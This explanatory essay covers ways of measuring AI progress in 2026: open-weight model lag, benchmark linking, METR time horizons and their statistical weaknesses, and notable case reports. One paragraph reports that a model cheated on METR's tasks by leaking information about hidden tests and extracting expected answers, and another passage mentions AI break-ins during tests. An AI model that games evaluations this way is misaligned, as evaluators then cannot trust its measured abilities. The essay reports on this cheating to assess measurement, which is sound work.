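lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio between the two models)

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that closed models could do tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, and that the closed models' time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Open-weight models therefore lagged by 5.5 × log₂(1.74) months, which is again 4.4 months.

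Other estimates of how far open-weight models lag range from three to ten months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used Artificial Analysis' scores and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, got a score that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

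The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills, but the choice between public and private tests also matters. *How far behind are open models?*, an older analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models' lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Contamination could explain this difference if it raised open-weight models' scores more than closed models' scores, but the private tests may instead have covered skills at which open-weight models were weaker.

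The estimate also depends on which models count as open. On the Intelligence Index, excluding Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, widens October's gap from 12 points to 26. All these estimates compare open models with public closed ones, so they understate the lag behind the strongest unreleased models.

### Joining old and new versions of a test

When a tester replaces part of a benchmark, old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, released on 27 October 2026, added two tests, revised three and removed three. Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index the same day to track capability over time on one continuous scale. The Intelligence Index is therefore better for comparing today's models on current tasks, and the Progress Index is better for comparing models from different years.

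Continuing a scale across a change of tests requires a rule for converting old scores into new ones. A tester can work out such a rule by running the same models on both versions and fitting a line:

new score = constant + β × old score

If β is 1, the new version only shifts every score by the same amount, and subtracting that amount joins the two series. Otherwise, the new version also stretches or compresses the differences between models.

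Costa tested this on METR's time horizons, using seven models that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its tasks. On a logarithmic scale, β was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A model with eight times another's horizon in version 1.0 would therefore have about 12 times the other's horizon in version 1.1 (8^1.206). Anyone who joined the two series by a simple shift would see faster progress, even though the models were the same.

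Seven models are too few to measure the stretch well. The factor of eight hardly changes at the lower end of the interval but becomes 18 at the upper end. Costa's regression also treats the old measurements as exact, but they contain errors, which tend to make a fitted slope too shallow. With seven models, the test could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 models under the same conditions, or fewer if the tester chose some very weak and some very strong ones.

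Comparisons between benchmarks also depend on how the scores are expressed. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The line relating the two sets of scores had a slope of 1.31 when they were plain percentages. The slope was 0.98 after a logistic conversion like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, so on that scale the new exam seemed to shift all the models' scores by about the same amount.

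The evidence on AI progress also comes from fewer sources than the number of data points suggests. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those 52 results are far from independent because they share tasks and methods, so a flaw in METR's tasks could affect all of them in the same direction.

Costa's audit, a single-author preprint, covers 62 AI systems that Costa selected partly because they suited a planned study of computing power and capability. The 73% figure therefore describes this collection, not the whole field. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on 41 benchmarks, most of them from other groups. Using this many makes the index less vulnerable to a flaw in any one test, but Epoch AI also has to estimate many more links between tests, some from only a few models.

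### Straight lines and exponentials

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the frontier has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024. On METR's chart of time horizons, the same models show exponential growth. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If a model with a score of 150 had a horizon of one hour, later models would compare like this:

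| Index score | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 150 | 1 hour |
| 155 | 2 hours |
| 160 | 4 hours |
| 165 | 8 hours |

The index rises by 5 from each row to the next, while the horizon rises by one hour, then two, then four. Progress therefore looks steady when measured by the index and accelerating when measured by the horizon.

It is tempting to ask which column shows the true growth of capability. But general capability has no natural unit, and benchmark scores cannot supply one. Let C stand for a model's capability on the index and D for a test's difficulty, and define a new capability K = e^C and a new difficulty B = e^D. The equation for the expected score then becomes

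expected score = K^slope/(K^slope + B^slope)

Both versions predict exactly the same score for each model on each test, so more data would not help to choose between them. Yet whenever C grows linearly, K grows exponentially.

Epoch AI holds that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. The equation guarantees only that, on any given test, equal steps on the index multiply the odds of success by the same factor. Whether going from odds of 1:9 to 1:3 is as big an improvement as going from 3:1 to 9:1 depends on what the model is for. The first step may be worth more to a researcher looking for a single proof, while someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised may care only about the second.

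The same difficulty affects any claim that AI is "twice as capable" as a year ago. The measurements are still useful, because many questions depend only on the order of the models. For example, if closed models first passed a certain score in March and an open-weight model first passed it in July, the lag is four months on either scale, since K rises whenever C does. Which public model leads, and whether a new one has beaten all the earlier ones, also depend only on order.

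Switching from C to K also preserves a sudden change of pace. If C starts to grow 1.85 times as fast on a particular day, so does K, because K's rate of growth is K times C's and K has the same value just before and just after the change. Any other smooth rescaling gives the same result. The lack of a natural unit is therefore no reason to dismiss the 2024 speed-up, provided it was sudden. A change of scale can, however, create or remove a gradual acceleration.

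Part of the 2024 speed-up could come from the tests, which were changing along with the models. Ho and colleagues say that their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. If the newer tests lean that way more than the older ones, the index gives increasing weight to what reasoning models do best. Running old and new models on a fixed, wide-ranging set of tasks would help to separate a real speed-up from the effect of changing tests, though the set would need tasks easy enough for models from 2022 and hard enough for those of 2026.

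## Measuring ability by how long tasks take people

METR's time horizon expresses capability in a familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, is hard to interpret without knowing other models' scores. METR's choice is based on an observation in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that models seem to have more trouble stringing many steps together than completing single steps. If a model got each step right 99% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would finish 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Real models catch some of their mistakes, but they still fail more often on longer tasks.

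### From timed tasks to a horizon

The method starts with tasks that take people very different amounts of time. Version 1.1 of METR's collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task has full instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then hires professionals to do the tasks and times them. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average, generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and are asked to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen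 and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's estimate instead.

Next METR connects the model to a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model on the main set, usually six or eight times per task. Software and human reviewers look for *reward hacking*, passing a test by exploiting a flaw in it. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models, so a model's absence from the chart is not evidence that it is weak.

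Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × log₂(H/t)))

Here t is the task's human time and H is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and the model's chance of success is 50%. The slope determines how steeply that chance falls with each doubling of task length. METR chooses the H and the slope that make the model's actual results most probable. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble each other, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

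An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the exponent has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = H/2^(1.386/slope)

Take an invented model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Its 80% horizon is 12/2^2.31, or about 2.4 hours. The rest of its curve looks like this:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
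| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 2.4 hours | 80% |
| 6 hours | 65% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 35% |
| 48 hours | 23% |

The 99% horizon of this model would be less than four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### How to read a horizon

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go. METR wants long tasks that can't easily be split up among people, such as debugging a system in which every repair reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour maths problems count only as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out.

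The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of similar length. GPT-5, whose horizon was then two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running a model again after it fails is therefore much less useful than a 50% chance of success would make it.

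An eight-hour horizon is also not enough for a model to replace someone who works eight-hour days. METR likens its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, who has to learn about the project first. An experienced employee could be much quicker. METR's tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards. In a follow-up study, METR found that models did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole rather than by automatic tests. Horizons based on companies' own work are also far shorter, as Naam's comparison showed.

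Other kinds of work can have very different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. For some tasks the measure hardly makes sense. According to Nguyen and Fithian, when METR tried it on questions about videos, the time people needed did not predict well whether a model would succeed. A curve of success rate against task time can still cross 50% then, but the crossing point is little help in telling which tasks the model can do.

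### How new tasks changed the old results

The horizons published in 2025 came from 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the instructions or human times of 53 more. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, one fewer than before the revision. The other 26 times were estimates.

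METR also moved the tests to different software, but this made little difference. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in the old software and 119 in the new. The changes below therefore come mainly from the new tasks and from chance.

| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
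| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Older models moved down and newer ones moved up, which makes the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, because each doubling takes about a fifth less time. But the daily growth rate of the horizon is 26% higher (165/131 = 1.26). Over a year, the horizon would grow 6.9-fold instead of 4.6-fold.

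METR thinks the trend changed because the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which can happen since it has no strict rule for choosing them. The old doubling time has a 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, which narrowly includes the new doubling time. This is weak reassurance, because METR calculates the interval as if it had drawn an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share most of theirs.

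The additional long tasks made the newest estimates more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the original tasks, and 2.3 times in version 1.1.

### Why the strongest model is the hardest to measure

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes version 1.1 as nearly saturated, and few of its tasks were long enough to show how quickly Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell with task length.

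The slope matters a great deal in such a case. Suppose a model clearly succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks, but longer tasks are scarce. A slope of 0.6 then puts its 50% horizon at 9.9 hours, while a slope of 0.5 puts it at 13.7 hours. Both curves pass through 80% at two hours, but the shallower one reaches 50% at a longer task length.

METR had been fitting slopes that were slightly too shallow because its software penalized steep ones. When METR corrected this in March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. An analysis that METR published the same month tested many other choices in the calculation.

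In one of these tests, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was better than the real one. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a one-minute task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower and move its 50% point to longer tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

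METR's other tests also lowered the model's 50% horizon:

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Public tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Public tasks left out, with noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

To test which curve was most reliable, METR hid one family of tasks at a time and used each curve to predict the model's results on it. The curve with a single slope for all models predicted best. Correcting for noise also changes its estimate only slightly, to 7 hours 51 minutes. This is a good reason to prefer an estimate of about eight hours to the published 12 hours.

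The noise comes from the figures for how long tasks take people. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Some tasks look long only because the person timed was slow or the expert guessed too high, and these errors are concentrated among the tasks rated longest. As a result, the strongest models get credit for harder work than they did. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The method is rough, since doubling the noise in the simulations sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

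The drop without the public tasks probably reflects a real strength of Claude Opus 4.6 in optimisation rather than contamination. Anyone can read 34 of the 228 tasks online, but Anthropic told METR that it had not used them in training, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the main ones. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of tasks about optimising machine-learning systems. Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of attempts on each of four of these, whereas Opus 4.5 had managed no more than 50% on any of the four. Other tests also found Opus 4.6 unusually good at optimisation. Even so, a different choice of a few tasks would have taken almost five hours off the estimate.

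All the horizons in the table lie within METR's very wide 95% interval. METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

Cheating by models also complicates these measurements. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one case the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Scoring them all as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat, but scoring them as successes would give the model credit for an ability METR was not trying to measure.

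### When a longer task is no harder

METR assumes in fitting its curve that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between length and difficulty from the data, treating it as the same for all 26 models. They found that length made almost no difference for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. A 20-minute task was about as difficult for the models as a three-minute one. Outside that range, METR's assumption fitted the data fairly well.

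A tenfold increase in the time horizon can represent very different amounts of progress. Going from three minutes to 30 minutes takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve on families of tasks left out of the fitting. It predicted results better than the standard method on all 12 measures, though for most individual models the difference was too small to be certain. The gain came mostly from models of the GPT-4 period, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new curve moved some of these models' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the two methods give almost the same horizons, so the correction changes estimates of past AI progress more than the current nowcast.

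Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the researchers' own improved horizons did. METR's chart seems to be an excellent record of how good models are at METR's tasks, but the conversion into minutes and hours is less reliable.

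Version 1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows whether the straight line continues past that point. If difficulty levelled off again between 40 and 200 hours, a small improvement in models would look like a huge jump in the horizon.

### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues presented results from a new set of tasks. The new set includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and open-ended tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

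*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. These figures fit the earlier measurements reasonably well. At that pace, the horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 46 hours by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. If Opus 4.6's true horizon was nearer eight hours, the September figure would be about 31 hours.

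Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Measuring them would be expensive, because four attempts at a 40-hour task add up to 160 hours of skilled work, and METR can use only the successful attempts. But METR's earlier analysis found that estimates are noisier than single timings, and averaging several timings reduces the noise further. A horizon of "a week" is therefore less certain than GPT-5's horizon of a few hours was, even though there are now tasks difficult enough for the test.

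Models did worse on tasks where a program cannot check the answer. In one such task, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use in their work. METR employees scored the designs and considered none of them useful. METR describes the best recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". Models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

These ratings show improvement that a count of useful designs would have missed, because that count was zero throughout. A design can perhaps meet a minimum standard without being good enough for a busy research group to adopt, which would reconcile the ratings with the verdict that no design was useful.

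In another task, models did less well than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also had trouble choosing between research proposals on TASTE. One likely reason is that developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a program can check thousands of answers quickly. That is easy for code and mathematics, but it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

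METR has too few judgement tasks to establish a trend. Calculating a doubling time requires scores that can be compared across many models and tasks, and "borderline above the bar" is a verdict on one kind of work. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that judgement tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The 3.6-month doubling time should therefore not be applied to research judgement, which could be improving faster or more slowly.

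### Why growth is easier to measure than length

Uncertainty in the human times affects the time horizons much more than it affects their doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis dated 29 November 2026 by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for three weaknesses of the human times: METR ignores failed attempts, has only a few successful attempts for many tasks, and relies on estimates where nobody succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another, applied in the same direction to every task, multiplied or divided the horizons by 2.3.

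The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose three models released four months apart have horizons of two, four and eight hours, and that METR's human times are all twice as long as they should be. The true horizons are then one, two and four hours. Every number on the chart was wrong by a factor of two, but the horizon still doubled every four months. On a logarithmic scale, a constant factor c only adds the same amount to every point:

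log₂(c × H) = log₂(c) + log₂(H)

The line moves up or down, but its slope stays the same. Random errors in the lengths of individual tasks also have a limited effect on the slope, because all the models attempt largely the same tasks and an error in one task's length affects many of their horizons together.

The horizons are hard to correct because the known errors bias them in opposite directions. METR's correction for noise lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful times, which leaves out people who worked for hours and never finished. If half of the engineers who try a task fail, the task is probably harder than the other half's times suggest.

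Errors that get larger or smaller as tasks get longer can distort the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to better engineers. For example, the human times might be correct for one-hour tasks, while an elite engineer took four hours on a task that would take a typical professional eight. If models progressed from the first task to the second over a year, their horizon would appear to have doubled twice, once every six months. Measured against typical professionals, it would have doubled three times, once every four months, so METR's chart would understate the pace of progress.

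Changing the tasks also has a larger effect than ErnestScribbler's variations. METR's January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, over twice as much as any of those variations did. The choice of starting year matters even more. With version 1.1, the doubling time is 197 days since 2019 (using the original estimates for the oldest models), 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. November's figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) falls between the last two, so it is not by itself evidence that progress has sped up again.

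## Public examples and case reports

A case report describes one result, such as a proof or a newly found software flaw. Case reports are often the first evidence of an ability that benchmarks miss. People usually publish them because the model succeeded, so they are little help in estimating how often it succeeds. A time horizon, by contrast, summarises a model's results on hundreds of tasks that METR chose in advance.

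### What one success or failure proves

One verified success shows that an AI system can do a task under the reported conditions. At a dinner in November 2026, someone asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was still several years away. The next morning he learned that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove a more general version of the hypothesis, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

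A success rate is much harder to infer. Suppose a model succeeds on its first and only attempt. If its true success rate were 5%, this would still happen one time in 20, so at the usual 95% standard the result rules out only rates below 5%. In the same way, a single failure rules out only rates above 95%. After n independent failures in a row, the highest rate not ruled out is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails every attempt at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 14% after 20 attempts and 3% after 100. A model that failed 100 times could therefore still have a success rate of one in 40.

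*Selection bias* makes a published success even less informative about how often a model succeeds. If a developer tries a model on 1,000 open problems and it solves 1% of them, the developer can announce ten solutions. The announcement would look the same if the model had tried only ten problems and solved them all. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Readers can't calculate a success rate from that number unless they know how many problems OpenAI's models tried.

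Selection also happens when many groups work on the same problem. A reader's comment on Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes a website where people contribute money and AI agents to a joint search for a proof that P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of computer science. If one such effort succeeds, far more people will hear about it than about the ones that failed.

Failures also go out of date faster than successes. A success remains a lower limit on what AI can do, but a failure applies only to one model with a particular scaffold and budget, and a better model may be released within weeks.

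### Six questions about a case

The following questions help to work out what a case report is evidence for:

- Who chose the problem? A developer can pick one that suits its model, perhaps after the model has already solved it. A problem that outsiders posed years ago is better evidence.
- How much did people steer? They may have suggested the approach, divided up the work or spotted the one promising draft among many.
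- How many attempts did it take? Announcements of a first-try success and of a success after 1,000 tries can look identical.
- What did it cost? On average, a success costs the price of an attempt divided by the success rate. At $200 per attempt and a 2% success rate, that is $10,000, plus the work of recognising the right answer.
- Who checked the result? The developer's own staff may have done so, or outside experts, or a program such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.
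- Did the answer already exist? If the model had read it during training, found it online or received it from a user, the case is evidence of recall or search rather than discovery.

Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability left out some details. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who accepted some of the results but could not tell under what conditions the model had found the security flaws, or what people had contributed.

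### Four cases from 2026

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network. On 23 November, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) showed how to find one without random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. The speedup is tiny, because the best earlier method was slower by a factor that stays below five for any network that could exist. But theorists had wanted this result for decades, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, had spent about two years on the problem.

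Aaronson quotes Khanna and colleagues as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers checked the proof, then simplified and clarified it. Researchers usually benefit from claiming more of the credit, so their account is more convincing than the same words from OpenAI would be. The quoted account doesn't include how many attempts the model needed or whether the three researchers had tried it on other problems first. Because GPT-6.2 Astra is public, other people could run it repeatedly and measure how often it finds the algorithm, as long as they kept it from reading the paper.

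In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a spanning-tree algorithm that they proved to be as fast as any possible one, up to a constant factor, but they could not determine how fast that was. The AI supplied the missing proof that linear time is possible, which implies that the 2002 algorithm already ran in linear time.

Axiom Math's case tests a different ability, because mathematicians already had the proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines.

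Axiom's target had already been proposed as a test for AI. In a 2024 discussion on a Lean community forum, one participant suggested making the classification a standard AI challenge, because its arguments need little advanced machinery but are far too long for people to translate. The same features make it a favourable case for AI agents, which can work on many parts at once.

People guided much of the work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and includes the blueprint that the team gave the agents at the start. But the project involved more than copying published proofs, because the team found a flaw in a published argument for one of the main steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and had to prove it another way.

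Lean checked every logical step, and the code is public. Lean cannot check whether the final statement means what mathematicians mean by the classification, so people still have to read that statement and the definitions behind it, though not all 43 million lines. Lean has had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 = 1, but Aaronson noted that by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had been withdrawn.

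The speed surprised people working on the same problem. On 3 September, Han (2026) reported in *China Science Daily* that a team based mainly at Tsinghua University had used AI to formalise four important theorems from the classification in seven months. Zhou Yuan, a member of the team, said that a complete formalisation was still a huge distance away, but Axiom announced one 53 days later. Zhou may have been right about the Tsinghua team's own system, but the remark was already nearly out of date as a nowcast of what AI could do anywhere. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes another project of this kind, finished in November, whose source was a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. This second success makes luck a less likely explanation for the first.

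In September Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. By early October nobody knew what the new system does, so the finding is evidence that Claude can find interesting sequences, but not yet useful ones.

CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of copying deliberately, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it does not train Claude on users'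 transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them.

If both statements are true, two groups may simply have found the same thing in nature. Claude's search would still be impressive for its speed, but it would no longer be an example of AI finding something people had missed. If Mestre is right about the guidance, even the speed is partly due to the people who knew where to look. A full record of the instructions Anthropic's staff gave the agents would help settle this.

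The fourth case concerns the "seed" numbers behind widely used US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects data on the internet. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 without explaining them, and some people suspected a backdoor. People searching for the source had relied on an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model took less than half an hour to find the real source, an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. This makes a backdoor much less plausible.

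An outsider, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, had set this problem three years earlier by announcing a bounty for the answer, and he then reproduced the result. Anyone can check an answer by running the generator and comparing the output with the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so even a trillion wrong guesses would have only about a 1 in 10^36 chance of matching one. The answer would be just as certain if Anthropic had made a thousand failed attempts first, although "half an hour" would then understate the effort. Outsiders cannot repeat the search, because the model is unreleased.

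### Lists of open problems

Public examples are less selective when they come from a list of problems fixed in advance. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Terence Tao, another mathematician, started a public record of what AI has contributed to them. The record separates new solutions from partial results and from cases where AI found a solution that someone had already published.

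This distinction became important in October 2025, when an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had in fact found existing papers that solved them. Bloom's site listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers. Finding them was useful, but it was evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than at solving open problems.

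Such records don't show how many attempts were made, because anyone can try an AI model on an Erdős problem and not report a failure. The problems also differ enormously in difficulty, and some had attracted very little attention, so ten solutions to neglected problems may be less impressive than one solution to a problem that experts had worked on for years.

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is closer to a benchmark. It is a fixed list of unsolved problems that mathematicians have seriously attempted, so a tester can run a model on all of them and count its failures. A program can check a proposed answer to each problem. Contamination is unlikely at first because nobody has solved the problems yet.

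Epoch AI's format narrows the range of mathematics tested. A program can easily check whether a proposed object has the required properties, but many important questions call for a proof, and the format leaves most of these out. Each problem can also test discovery only once, because the published solution is then available to later models.

### Estimating Mythos' hacking ability from public evidence

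Case reports are most useful when combined with other evidence. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so most outsiders could not test it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore estimated the model's cyber capabilities from public benchmark scores, counts of software flaws and reports from organisations with access.

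Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap in both finding and exploiting security flaws. To assess exploitation, Epoch AI used a modified version of its Capabilities Index method to combine about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

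Some people had thought that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, partly because they were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Saturation also hid the difference on several older tests, but newer tests showed it more clearly. One newer test, ExploitGym, contains 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that attackers could fully exploit only 60–70% of them. Epoch AI set the maximum at 65%, so a model that exploited 39% of all the flaws would get an adjusted score of 60%.

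Epoch AI took many of these scores from developers' reports and read others off published charts, rather than running the tests itself. An error in a developer's testing would carry over into the estimate, though it would have to affect several benchmarks to explain a seven-month lead.

For finding flaws, Epoch AI had no suitable benchmark and looked at real discoveries instead. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, or 2.4 and 3.6 times as high. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and

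flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

The count alone doesn't show whether a 3.6-fold increase came from a model that finds 3.6 times as many flaws per dollar, or from three times the spending on a model that finds only 20% more flaws per dollar (3 × 1.2 = 3.6).

Users disagreed about Mythos Preview. Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier AI models had already been very good at finding flaws. The curl result could also mean that few flaws were left to find, in which case even a much better model would have looked mediocre.

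Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Its advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious, which saves people time. Epoch AI estimated the two abilities separately, since a single verdict on "hacking" would have overstated the gain in finding flaws and understated the gain in exploiting them.

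### Do the announcements mislead?

In their September 2026 article *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that such announcements give a false picture of AI. They discuss Anthropic's claims about Mythos, several break-ins by AI models during tests, and mathematical results from Anthropic and OpenAI. They say that when experts looked closely, they found that the break-ins resulted from poor security and the mathematics was less novel than it had seemed. Gebru and Bender also object to phrases such as "rogue models", which they say shift responsibility from companies to products.

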